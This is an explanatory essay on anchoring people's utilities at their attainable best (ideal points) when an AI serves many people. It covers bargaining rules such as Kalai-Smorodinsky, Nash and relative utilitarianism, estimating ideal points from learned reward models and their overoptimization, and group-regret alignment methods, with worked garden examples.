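# Estimating each person's best attainable outcome by optimizing a learned model of their preferences

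## What an ideal point is and how optimization estimates it

In the theory of bargaining and group decisions, a group's ideal point lists the highest utility each member could get if the group decided everything in that member's favour. A group can seldom reach all these maxima at once, because what suits one member best rarely suits the others. The maxima help measure how well a compromise treats each person, since 6 units of utility is a good result for someone who could have had at most 7 but a poor one for someone who could have had 60. Yu (1973), in *A Class of Solutions for Group Decision Problems*, introduced the idea as the "utopia point", and Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for sharing gains that uses such maxima.

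An AI system that acts for many people has to trade one person's interests against another's, which requires a common scale for their utilities. One way to set the top of each person's scale is to fit a model to that person's preferences and search everything the AI could do for the course of action the model rates highest. That rating is an estimate of the person's entry in the ideal point. Its quality depends on both the model and the search, since a strong search may find courses of action that the model rates wrongly.

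### Why utilities need anchors

Economists infer a person's utilities from her choices between lotteries. Suppose an AI manages a garden for two neighbours, Ana and Ben. Ana is indifferent between a mixed garden for certain and a gamble that gives a vegetable garden with probability 0.6 and bare ground otherwise. The mixed garden then lies six tenths of the way from bare ground to vegetables on her scale. Her choices reveal only proportions like this one. *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism* (Karni and Weymark, 2024) states that such utilities, called von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, are unique only up to an increasing affine transform. Replacing u with c + b × u, where b is positive, leaves every preference between lotteries unchanged. Ana's utilities for bare ground, the mixed garden and vegetables could therefore be 0, 6 and 10, or 50, 110 and 150.

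This freedom is harmless for Ana alone, but it matters when someone adds her utilities to Ben's. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) point out that doubling one person's reward function can change which course of action maximizes the group's total without changing that person's own favourite. Observing the person's behaviour cannot show which of the two functions is right, because both predict the same behaviour.

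The remedy is to choose two anchors for each person, an outcome or utility level that counts as 0 and another that counts as 1. The ideal point can serve as the upper anchor, but some methods fix the unit without it. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) models each stakeholder's utility as a weighted sum of an option's features, scales every list of weights to the same Euclidean length, and averages the lists. It notes that aggregation requires some common normalization and that a different one would work as well.

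Anchors make the addition well defined, but they don't guarantee that the result is fair to Ana and Ben. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that treating the 0-to-1 scale as comparable between people is a normative judgment. This comparison treats everyone as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they do not.

### Policies, feasible sets and ideal points

A policy is a rule that says what the AI does in each situation. Alamdari and colleagues model the environment as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability that each action in each state leads to each next state. A policy then gives the probability of every action in every state. Write U_i(π) for the expected utility that person i gets from policy π. The feasible set is the set of all policies the AI could carry out. The same name serves for the combinations of utilities these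 policies give people, which is how Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, uses it. Person i's ideal point is

a_i = max U_i(π), taken over all policies π in the feasible set.

A person's ideal point is the highest value a policy can achieve for them in expectation, which may be far below the value of the best outcome anyone can imagine. Suppose a patient values full recovery at 100 and no change at 0. If the best treatment plan open to the AI offers a 30 percent chance of recovery and otherwise changes nothing, her ideal point is 30. She may recover fully and end up at 100, but no policy gives her 100 on average.

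Letting the AI randomize between policies does not raise anyone's ideal point, because a lottery's expected utility is an average of its outcomes' utilities, and an average cannot exceed its largest term. Lotteries do make more compromises possible. Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, gives the example of a couple who disagree about whether to go to the park or the movies and can agree to toss a coin. Such lotteries make the feasible set of utilities convex, meaning that it contains every point on the straight line between any two of its members.

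Terminology varies across the literature. Kıbrıs uses the term "aspiration payoff" and takes the maximum only over agreements that leave nobody worse off than no agreement. *A characterization of the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution by disagreement point monotonicity* calls this narrower maximum the "ideal point". Treutlein takes the maximum over the whole feasible set, as the definition above does. Only the wider definition counts a policy that benefits Ana greatly by leaving Ben worse off than no agreement when determining her ideal point. In voting theory, "ideal point" means a voter's most preferred position, not the utility of that position.

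If the environment is small and someone has written down the person's utilities, a_i is easy to compute. Alamdari and colleagues express U_i(π) as a weighted sum of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The possible frequencies satisfy linear constraints, so finding the maximum is a linear program, which standard methods can solve exactly. But nobody can list the possible policies of a language model that answers open-ended requests, and Ana's utility function hasn't been written down, so both the function and its maximum have to be estimated.

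### How the estimate comes about

The procedure begins with comparisons from one person. Ana sees two things the AI might do, say two answers to the same request, and picks the one she prefers, and she does this many times over. Engineers then train a reward model to predict her picks. In the experiments of Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, a reward model is a language model with an added output that gives each response a single score. A common assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, links scores to choices: Ana picks response x over response y with probability

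1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x) − r(y)))),

where r is the score. The fitted r is her learned utility.

Only the difference between two scores enters the formula, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change any prediction. Gao and colleagues therefore recentred every reward model so that the starting policy scored 0 on average. The formula does fix a unit, but that unit depends on how consistently a person chooses. More consistent choices produce more widely spread scores, regardless of how much the person has at stake. Learning a utility function from comparisons therefore does little to solve the problem of anchors.

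Learning a preference model also takes a lot of data. Gao and colleagues' reward models, whatever their size, did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Few people would make that many, so using the procedure on a large population would probably require pooling data across people.

The simplest search method is best-of-n, which Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. It draws n candidates from a reference policy (usually the AI before optimization), scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest score. With language models, a candidate is normally one response to one prompt. Doing this at every prompt amounts to a new policy. Because the ideal point is an expectation, the number to record is that policy's average learned utility over the prompts, rather than the single highest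 score.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself, in many small steps that raise its expected score. Engineers often add a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, so that the training maximizes

expected score − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The KL divergence in this expression measures how far the optimized policy π has moved from the reference policy π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over responses y drawn from π. It equals 0 when the two policies are identical and grows as π favours responses that π_ref would rarely give. The optimal policy for the penalized problem gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β). A large β keeps this policy near π_ref, while a β close to 0 puts almost all the probability on the responses with the highest scores. A KL budget similarly limits how far π can move, by capping the divergence.

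For best-of-n there is a formula for the distance:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

Each response has a rank between 0 and 1, equal to the fraction of the reference policy's draws that score no higher. A single draw's rank is uniformly distributed over that interval. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its rank has density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of this density over the best draw's distribution gives the distance, log n − (n − 1)/n. The distance grows very slowly with the number of draws. With natural logarithms, it is about 1.4 for 10 draws, 5.9 for 1,000, and 10 for the 60,000 that Gao and colleagues used in their longest run.

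The derivation assumes that ties never occur. Many papers quoted the result as exact, but Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In their counterexample, a policy has two equally likely responses, one scoring 0 and the other 1. As n grows, best-of-n returns the better one nearly every time. The true divergence never exceeds log 2 (about 0.69), but the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to exact when each possible response is so improbable that the n draws rarely contain a repeat, as is often the case for long texts. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the same expression as a bound in a different way and adds bounds for several other measures of distance.

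Reinforcement learning can move further from the starting policy, since each step builds on the policy that the previous step produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence from the starting policy grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. They warn against using KL divergence to compare the two methods, because reinforcement learning needs much more of it to achieve the same gain in score.

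When the search stops, the average learned utility of the final policy becomes Ana's estimated ideal point. The procedure is then repeated for Ben and everyone else. Fitting people separately is an established technique. *Provable Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) learns one reward function for each party and then optimizes a welfare function over all of them. This procedure adds a separate search for each person, used only to produce a number for the scale.

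### Rules that use the number, and one that does not

Let x_i be the utility person i gets from a proposed compromise, and d_i the utility she gets if the group reaches no compromise (the disagreement point). Her share of her ideal gain is (x_i − d_i)/(a_i − d_i), which is 0 at the disagreement point and 1 at her ideal point.

Relative utilitarianism adds up the shares:

maximize Σ (x_i − d_i)/(a_i − d_i).

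Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, define the rule as normalizing each person's utilities to run from 0 to 1 and then adding them up. Karni and Weymark set the zero at the person's worst alternative. Peitler (2023), in *Rational Bargaining*, sets the zero at the disagreement point, as the formula here does.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution looks at whoever has the smallest share:

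maximize min_i (x_i − d_i)/(a_i − d_i).

For two people with lotteries available, this gives both the same share. On a graph, the solution is where the straight line from the disagreement point to the ideal point leaves the feasible set. A short menu of options may contain no point on that line. In that case, *The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) uses the efficient option with the largest minimum share.

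Yu's rule minimizes the distance to the ideal point:

minimize (Σ (a_i − x_i)^p)^(1/p), with p at least 1.

Yu and Leitmann (1974), in *Compromise Solutions, Domination Structures, and Salukvadze's Solution*, call a_i − x_i the individual's regret. With p = 2 the rule uses straight-line distance, and as p goes to infinity it minimizes the largest regret. With p = 1 the ideal point doesn't affect the choice, because the sum of the regrets is a constant minus the sum of the utilities. Yu and Leitmann also warn that rescaling one person's utility changes the answer. Applying the rule to shares instead of raw utilities fixes this. Then p = 1 gives relative utilitarianism, and infinite p gives the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule in its max-min form. The three rules can share the same anchors and differ only in the weight they put on whoever does worst.

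The Nash solution does without the ideal point:

maximize Π (x_i − d_i), over compromises that leave nobody below d_i.

Doubling Ana's utilities doubles every product and leaves their order alone, so the rule needs no upper anchor.

In the garden example, the AI has three policies. If the neighbours fail to agree, the ground stays bare and both get 0. Ana's ideal point is 10 and Ben's is 20.

| Policy | Ana | Ben | Ana's share | Ben's share | Sum of shares | Smaller share | Product of utilities |
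|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetables | 10 | 8 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 80 |
| Mixed | 6 | 12 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 72 |
| Flowers | 1 | 20 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 20 |

Relative utilitarianism and the Nash solution pick vegetables, while the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule picks the mixed garden. Applied to raw utilities, Yu's rule with p = 2 also picks the mixed garden, but only narrowly (at a distance of 8.9, against 9 for flowers and 12 for vegetables). Adding the raw utilities favours flowers, which total 21 against 18 for each of the other options. If Ana's utilities are expressed in units a tenth the size, they become 100, 60 and 10. The raw sum and Yu's rule on raw utilities then both switch to vegetables, though nobody's preferences have changed. The other three rules choose as before.

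Allowing lotteries changes what some of the rules choose. A 60 percent chance of vegetables and a 40 percent chance of flowers gives Ana 6.4 and Ben 12.8, a share of 0.64 each. Both prefer this to the mixed garden, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule now chooses it. The Nash solution also changes to a lottery, with a 7 in 9 chance of vegetables. Relative utilitarianism still chooses vegetables for certain, because a lottery's sum of shares is an average of the sums in the table and so can't exceed the highest of them.

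### The learned maximum, the true maximum and what lies between

The table takes Ben's 20 as given. An AI that follows the estimation procedure has only his learned utility, written Û, and a policy π̂ that maximizes it. Three quantities are then easy to confuse:

- the learned maximum, Û(π̂), which is the rating that the procedure tries to record;
- the attained utility, U(π̂), which is what Ben would really get from that policy;
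- the true maximum, max U(π), which is his ideal point.

Suppose the search finds an elaborate scheme of ponds and exotic shrubs that the model rates at 26, but Ben would get only 15 from living with it. The best any policy could do for him is still 20. Inflation, the amount by which the estimate exceeds the true ideal point, is therefore 6. If the AI carries out the scheme, Ben falls 5 short of his best. The model's rating exceeds what he gets by 11, the sum of the inflation and the shortfall.

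Experiments usually report that gap. Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment, trained smaller "proxy" models on its choices, and compared proxy and gold scores as optimization went on. They first recalibrated the proxy scores so that both were in the same units. The attained utility can't exceed the true maximum, so the gap between proxy and gold scores at the learned optimum is at least as large as the inflation and may be much larger.

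Inflation can also be negative, because the model may underrate the things Ben likes best or the search may stop before it reaches the learned maximum. Designers see only the recorded number, but they can learn the attained utility by having Ben judge the policy against outcomes he knows well. If the policy is worth 15 to him, his ideal point is at least 15. It might be higher, since the search may have missed a policy that suits him better.

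## The case for anchoring on what the AI can attain

When Ana complains about a compromise, a natural reply is to ask what else the group could have done for her. Yu's rule compares each decision with the utopia point, which is made up of the best outcome the group could bring about for each member. It chooses the decision closest to that point, and Yu calls the distance "group regret". Ana can't reasonably blame the AI for her garden's lack of a sea view if no policy would provide one, but she can object if it planted flowers when it could have planted vegetables. If one policy is best for everyone, its group regret is zero and the rule selects it.

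*Some New Results on Compromise Solutions for Group Decision Problems* proves that, under certain conditions, the compromise changes continuously with the parameter p in this distance, so a small disagreement within the group about p leads to only a small disagreement about what to do.

Regret also needs a common unit, as Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) illustrate in *Maximin Relative Improvement*. They fitted a single formula to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from their ages. Using age could improve predictions over a simple guess of the average about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers. Minimizing the largest raw regret achieved 82 percent of the possible improvement for non-white workers, but it made predictions for white workers worse than the simple guess, by 74 percent of their possible improvement. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule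 gave both groups 57 percent of their possible improvement. It can't leave anyone below the baseline when the baseline is an option, because the baseline already gives everyone a share of zero. In 26 percent of the 400 combinations of state, feature and grouping that Han and colleagues examined, one group's possible improvement was more than twice the other's.

### New options should not hurt the person they favour

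Kalai and Smorodinsky defended the ideal point by asking what should happen when the feasible set grows. They proved that only one rule for two people satisfies four axioms. Nash's solution satisfies three of them (efficiency, equal treatment of people in symmetric positions, and independence from the units of utility) but not the fourth, monotonicity. Suppose new options appear while the disagreement point and Ana's ideal point stay the same. Monotonicity requires that Ben end up with at least as much as before. Whatever utility Ana gets, the group can now give Ben at least as much as it could before, so the new options are no reason to give him less.

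Nash's solution can violate this axiom. Suppose the AI is choosing what to plant in Ana and Ben's new plot. Vegetables are worth 10 to Ana and 0 to Ben, flowers are worth 0 to Ana and 10 to Ben, and a mixed garden is worth 7.5 to each. Bare ground is worth 0 to both, and the AI may use lotteries. Both rules choose the mixed garden. The AI then learns to grow a vegetable garden with a flower border, worth 10 to Ana and 7 to Ben.

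| Options | Nash: Ana, Ben | Kalai-Smorodinsky: Ana, Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Original three gardens | 7.5, 7.5 | 7.5, 7.5 |
| With the bordered garden | 10, 7 | 7.7, 7.7 |
| With a better flower garden too, worth 11 to Ben | 10, 7 | 7.3, 8.1 |

With the bordered garden available, Ben can get more utility at every level of Ana's utility between 0 and 10. If Ana gets 7.5, for example, a lottery between the bordered garden and flowers gives him 7.75. Yet Nash's solution lowers his utility from 7.5 to 7, because the bordered garden has the largest product of their utilities, 70. His utility stays at 7 even when his best option rises to 11. The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule raises his utility in both cases.

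The last row also shows that the axiom guarantees little to everyone else. Ana's options are no worse than at the start, but she ends up with 7.3 instead of 7.5 because Ben's ideal point has risen. A stronger form of monotonicity would ensure that neither of them loses when the feasible set grows. Han and colleagues note that the egalitarian solution, which equalizes raw gains, satisfies this stronger form, but it depends on the units used for each person's utility.

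Monotonicity also affects incentives. *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026) applies bargaining rules to households that both use and generate electricity. It favours the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule partly because a household that raises its own ideal point by investing in better equipment should not end up worse off as a result. Under Nash's solution, Ben would have a reason to keep the AI from learning about flower borders.

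The result does not fully extend to larger groups. Han and colleagues cite a 1979 proof by Roth that no rule for three or more people can satisfy all four axioms. *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution* (Imai, 1983) offers a replacement rule that maximizes the smallest share of ideal gain, then the second smallest, and so on. Its weaker monotonicity axiom protects a person only if the new options leave the possibilities among the other people unchanged. An AI serving millions would therefore offer a narrower guarantee than the two-person theorem suggests.

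### Deriving relative utilitarianism from the treatment of chance

Peitler reaches the same anchor by a different argument. Suppose an arbitrator must give one indivisible item to either Ana or Ben. Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both call for a fair coin toss. But an arbitrator who maximizes expected utility values the toss at the average of the two outcomes, which can't exceed the value of the better one. The arbitrator might be indifferent between tossing the coin and choosing a recipient, but could never strictly prefer the toss, so Peitler calls both solutions irrational.

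The axiom of no benefit from randomization generalizes this. If a rule picks an option when lotteries are unavailable, that option must still be among its picks when they become available. A companion axiom, convexity, requires that if a rule picks two options when lotteries are available, it also picks every lottery between them. Peitler adds efficiency, independence from units, symmetric treatment and a weak form of independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that deleting options the rule did not pick leaves its choice unchanged if everyone's ideal point stays the same. Only relative utilitarianism satisfies all six axioms. Peitler considers only options that leave nobody below the disagreement point, so the maxima here are the narrower kind.

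For two people the proof is short:

1. Rescale utilities so that each person's ideal point is 1. Take a menu whose efficient options are (1, x) and (x, 1). By symmetry, the rule picks both.
2. Allow lotteries. Both options remain picks, because randomizing brings no benefit, and by convexity so does every mixture of them. The picks now fill the line on which the two utilities add up to 1 + x.
3. Take any other menu with the same ideal points, and choose x so that 1 + x is the highest sum it offers. This menu lies inside the one from step 2 and touches the line. Since the ideal points match, weak independence says that the rule picks whatever lies on the line, which is whatever has the highest sum.

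Many people think the coin toss is fairer than giving the item to Ben, since it gives Ana a chance. Peitler answers that the toss may appeal for reasons the example should exclude. People may enjoy being treated symmetrically, in which case a public toss is a different and better outcome than a secret one. A toss is also a sensible way to break a tie, and it stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Someone who would still insist on a secret toss by an unbiased arbitrator has to reject the axiom. Peitler also cites the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators decide clearly for one side in over 94.5 percent of cases. That figure is weak support, since the arbitrators in those cases had facts and arguments to distinguish the parties.

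The theorem's support for the ideal point depends on weak independence, the axiom that mentions it. Peitler shows that Nash's stronger version, which ignores ideal points, is incompatible with the other five axioms, so the choice has to depend on the menu in some way. The ideal point is a natural candidate because Nash's solution and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both satisfy the weaker version. However, rival theorems with other axioms support scales that stay fixed when the menu changes.

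The two theorems also support different rules. In the garden example, the choice under relative utilitarianism changes from the mixed garden, where the shares sum to 1.5, to the bordered one, where they sum to 1.7. Ben drops from 7.5 to 7, as he does under Nash's solution. Anyone who finds both monotonicity and Peitler's axioms compelling can't keep them all, but the ideal point would remain the anchor either way.

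### Scaling utilities over an agent's policies

Stuart Armstrong, an AI alignment researcher, came to the problem through work on moral uncertainty with Owen Cotton-Barratt, Toby Ord and Will MacAskill. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* presents this work, which considers an agent that is unsure which of several moral theories is right. Each theory has its own utility function, so the agent needs a common scale, just as an AI serving several people does. Armstrong takes the expected utility of every deterministic policy open to the agent and compares five ways to rescale these values.

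| Normalization | What it sets equal to 1 | Unaffected by duplicate policies? | Unaffected by splitting a world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min-max | best minus worst | yes | yes |
| Mean-max | best minus average | no | yes |
| Min-mean | average minus worst | no | yes |
| Variance | variance across policies | no | no |
| Mean difference | average gap between two random policies | no | no |

The test of duplicates adds a policy that everyone values the same as an existing one. In the earlier garden, vegetables, the mixed garden, flowers and bare ground are worth 10, 6, 1 and 0 to Ana, and 8, 12, 20 and 0 to Ben. Mean-max divides Ana's utilities by 5.75 and Ben's by 10, and vegetables then have the highest sum. Suppose the AI could also buy the same flower seeds from another shop. Counting this as a fifth policy lowers Ana's average and raises Ben's, so the divisors become 6.4 and 8. Flowers now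 have the highest sum, even though no new kind of garden is available. Min-max chooses vegetables both times, because a duplicate can't change anyone's best or worst outcome.

The other test splits a world into two that differ only in ways nobody cares about. Suppose the AI must choose between an action worth 0 to Ana and one worth 1. The variance is 0.25. Now suppose the AI first sees a distant star, which is equally likely to look slightly red or slightly blue. It then has four policies, because it can choose either action for each colour. They are worth 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1, so the variance falls to 0.125, while the best, worst and average values stay the same. If such irrelevant details arise mostly in situations that matter to Ana, normalizing by variance gives her extra weight for no reason.

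These tests show that min-max doesn't depend on how someone counts policies or describes the world, but not that the distance from best to worst is the right measure of a person's stake. Armstrong finds mean-max more appealing, because the worst policy seems irrelevant and using it as a reference point may invite extortion. A reader objected that min-max lets extremely remote possibilities determine behaviour. Armstrong replied that both ends are expected utilities of policies the agent could follow, which makes them less remote than the best and worst outcomes that could ever happen. This supports setting the maximum at what the AI can attain rather than at the best outcome anyone can imagine.

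*Normalising utility as willingness to pay* interprets these scales as the amount of utility Ana would give up elsewhere to take control of the decision. Under min-max, she would take control from an enemy who wants the worst for her, and under mean-max from a random process. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution uses the amount she would give up to move from the default outcome to full control. Dividing by this amount makes control worth the same to everyone. On this reading, the ideal point expresses a kind of political equality, in which each person has an equal claim on what the AI does, however intense their feelings. Variance normalization and Nash's solution do not fit this interpretation.

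In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Armstrong later proposed replacing the random policy with a random dictator, which picks one person by lot and follows that person's optimal policy. He argued that nobody can say precisely what a random policy is, and that such a policy includes actions no one would want. The new method divides each person's utility by the gap between their ideal point and the utility they would expect from the lottery. It passes both tests, but it requires the optimal policies, not just their values, because Ana's baseline depends on how she would fare under Ben's optimal policy.

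With two people, the method always rates their favourite policies equally, because each favourite puts the person who prefers it one unit above the lottery and the other person one unit below. In larger groups, a shared second choice can beat everyone's favourite. Suppose each of n people values their own favourite at 1, a shared second choice at 0.5 and everything else at 0. The scaling is then the same for everyone, and the shared choice wins whenever n is more than 2.

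A more serious problem is that majorities count twice. Suppose nine people want one policy, a tenth wants another, and each values their favourite at 1 and the other at 0. The lottery already gives each of the nine an expected utility of 0.9, which is 0.1 below their best outcome, so the method multiplies their utilities by 10. The tenth person is 0.9 below their best outcome, so their multiplier is about 1.1. The majority therefore outweighs the minority by 81 to 1, compared with 9 to 1 under min-max. Armstrong acknowledges the double counting and reports that the obvious fixes make the scale discontinuous.

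### Alignment methods that find an optimum for each group

Some training methods for language models already compare a shared policy with what each group could have had. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, start with preference data from people whose types are unknown. Their algorithm alternates between estimating how likely each person is to belong to each type and training a separate policy for each type on the data weighted accordingly. It then trains one shared policy to minimize the largest regret, where the regret of type k is

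R_k(π) = E[r_k under π_k*] − E[r_k under π].

Here r_k is the type's reward and π_k* is its own optimal policy, so the method measures regret from each group's optimum. But π_k* maximizes reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, so it is the best policy near the starting point and may not be the best overall. The regret is also in raw units of reward, so the criterion is Yu's rule with infinite p (plus a KL penalty), not the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule. It could therefore neglect a group with little to gain, as happened to white workers in the North Dakota example.

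Chidambaram and colleagues simulated users from opinion polls in Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan. The largest regret was 1.73 with their method, 3.18 with a single policy trained on all the data, and 3.54 with a uniform mixture of the separate policies. On personality-trait data, the figures were 3.44, 4.14 and 6.26, so their method had a much smaller advantage over the single policy. In the polling experiment, three of the four countries had no positive regret, meaning that the shared policy earned them at least as much reward as their recorded optimum. Either users in those countries had very similar preferences, or some of the recorded optima were below the true ones.

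Finding the groups can also be impossible with the usual data, in which users choose between two responses. If half of all users have exactly opposite tastes to the other half, every comparison splits evenly, just as it would if everyone were indifferent. Chidambaram and colleagues point out that adding users doesn't fix this if each gives only one comparison. Choices among three responses can reveal the groups, under certain conditions on the data and on the form of the reward.

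*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) presents a more recent method that uses groups the designers name in advance. These groups may overlap, as parents and people who work from home do. Each group's benchmark is the highest average utility it could get from any fixed lottery over responses within a KL budget. A group's distortion is this benchmark divided by the average utility it actually gets, so a distortion of 1.08 means that its own best lottery would give it 8 percent more. The policy can give different lotteries to people in different groups, which makes conflicts less severe than when everyone shares one garden.

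Their algorithm never calculates the benchmark. It keeps one candidate lottery for each group, serves each user a weighted mixture of the candidates for that user's groups, and updates them after each comparison. Training runs for a preset number of comparisons. With high probability, no fixed lottery within the budget then beats the final policy by much in pairwise comparisons within any group, and the possible margin shrinks as the number of comparisons grows. If choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1, each group's distortion then approaches at most

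(β/2) × (e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1),

where β measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. The bound is about 1.08 when β is 1 and 2.07 when β is 4. It worsens as choices become more reliable, because a person who always picks the better option reveals nothing about how much better it is.

In an experiment with 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, the average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning from human feedback, which trains one lottery for the whole population. An untrained uniform lottery achieved 1.12, so most of the improvement over Nash learning came from avoiding harm to subgroups. With model-generated ratings of six answers to a question, the distortion was 1.07, compared with 1.36 under Nash learning and 1.74 under the uniform lottery. Both menus were small enough for Brodkey and colleagues to compute each group's true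 benchmark from held-out ratings, which would be impossible for open-ended requests.

Other recent methods for several groups don't use these optima. *Projection Optimization* (2025) minimizes the distance between the policy's rewards and a target set for each group. Designers must choose the targets, and a modest target can make a group look well served when the AI could have done much better for it. Brodkey and colleagues similarly criticize an earlier method that minimizes the largest training loss of any group, because a group with a low loss may still be far from its best attainable outcome.

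### Finding the maxima and preventing manipulation

A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* objected that enumerating all of an agent's policies is often intractable, or open to exploitation by an adversary, and suggested normalizing by some kind of variance, which is easy to estimate from a sample. Sampling is much worse at finding maxima than at estimating variance. If one policy in a million reaches Ana's ideal point, a random sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1 percent chance of including one. But normalizing by variance fails both of Armstrong's tests.

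Finding a maximum does not always require enumerating every option, and it is easy when there are few. *Beyond Predictions* (2025) applies the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule to loan decisions that affect a bank, an applicant and a regulator, and each party's ideal payoff is the largest on a short list. When evaluating an option takes substantial resources, *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization* (2021) recommends the same rule because it returns a single compromise without mapping every efficient one. For language models, training replaces enumeration. The number of searches grows with the number of people or groups, and they require considerable computation. Chidambaram and colleagues used a less demanding approximation because their full objective requires constant text generation and access to every group's policy at once.

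A KL budget makes the search easier by shrinking the feasible set. It also changes the anchor from the best the AI could do for Ana to the best it could do for her while staying close to its current behaviour. If her favourite policies are unusual, her ideal point may fall a lot while Ben's hardly changes.

Someone might try to exploit the scaling by adding policies to the menu. Adding many copies of a policy has no effect on min-max. Adding a policy that Ben loves raises his ideal point, which makes each unit of his utility count for less in relative utilitarianism. An attainable maximum limits this tactic, because the AI must be able to carry out the new policy. People can also misreport their preferences. Armstrong accepts that his scales sometimes reward lying, and considers the problem unavoidable in bargaining.

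Peitler designed a game that discourages exaggeration. Each player proposes an outcome and claims how much utility it would give each person on the 0-to-1 scale. If everyone makes the same proposal, it takes effect. If there are exactly two different proposals and their total claimed utilities differ, each person in turn accepts or rejects the one with the higher total. Suppose that proposal lists a mixed garden as worth 0.8 to Ana. If she rejects it, she gets an 80 percent chance of choosing any outcome she likes and a 20 percent chance of the disagreement outcome. This gamble is worth 0.8 to her, so she rejects the proposal if the garden is worth less than that to her. Peitler proves that, under certain assumptions, the equilibrium outcomes are exactly those that maximize the sum of shares and leave everyone strictly better off than disagreement.

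The arbitrator doesn't need to know anyone's utilities or search for anyone's maximum, but the players do have to know one another's utilities. That is plausible for two neighbours but not for the users of a large AI system. Ana also has to know what she would do with full control. If finding her best policy takes a powerful search, she can't value the gamble correctly until someone has run it.

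## The case for scales that do not use the attainable best

Suppose the AI in the original garden example learns to build Ana a greenhouse, which would be worth 16 to her and 0 to Ben. Her ideal point rises from 10 to 16, so relative utilitarianism gives each unit of her utility less weight. The sum of shares for vegetables, previously the highest at 1.4, drops to 1.03. The greenhouse scores 1.00 and flowers score 1.06, so the AI plants flowers. Ana's utility falls from 10 to 1 because the AI gained the ability to build a greenhouse, even though it doesn't build one.

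One objection to using the attainable best is that the choice between vegetables and flowers should not depend on a greenhouse that nobody gets. The three main ways to avoid this dependence are to measure everyone against a fixed list of outcomes, to make a small amount of some resource count the same for everyone, or to use Nash's solution, which needs no upper anchor. An impossibility theorem implies that each of these has a drawback.

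### What a rule has to give up

Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, consider a planner who uses everyone's preferences to rank the options on a menu. The menu holds what is feasible now, and it belongs to a larger set of all possible alternatives. Five conditions look reasonable:

- The planner's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
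- If everyone finds one option at least as good as another, the planner does too. If someone also strictly prefers it, so does the planner.
- Exchanging people's preferences leaves the ranking unchanged.
- Preferences about options outside the menu don't affect the ranking (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
- Removing options from the menu doesn't affect the ranking of the rest (menu independence).

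No rule satisfies all five. This result is closely related to a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who assumed menu independence without stating it. Peitler and Schlag think a planner should be rational, benevolent and impartial, so they keep the first three conditions. They argue that independence of irrelevant alternatives and menu independence both make the planner ignore useful information.

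Their example against independence of irrelevant alternatives, which they credit to Pearce, involves five kindergarten children. Four prefer option x and one prefers option y. Under x, the four get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies a terrifying death. Under y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth recovers. Almost anyone would choose y, even though most of the children prefer x. The planner can detect the difference in stakes from preferences alone by considering outcomes that are not on the menu. For each of the first four children, it can consider an outcome in which that child dies and the others get 1,001 toys. Compared with that outcome, one toy makes hardly any difference to the child. Independence of irrelevant alternatives forbids using such outcomes to choose between x and y.

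In Amartya Sen's example against menu independence, someone at a dinner table leaves the last apple in the basket but would take one if there were two. The second apple changes what it means to take the first, and a newly feasible option might similarly change what counts as a fair compromise.

### Two theorems about where the scale ends

To weaken these two conditions, Peitler and Schlag call an option comparable to a set of others if each person finds some lottery over that set, which may differ from person to person, exactly as good as the option. This means nobody thinks the option is better than everything in the set or worse than everything in it.

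Suppose the planner weakens independence of irrelevant alternatives, requiring only that removing comparable options leave the ranking unchanged. The planner must then scale each person's utilities from 0 at the worst option on the menu to 1 at the best, and add them up. Peitler and Schlag call this menu-contingent utilitarianism, which is relative utilitarianism with the attainable best as the top of the scale.

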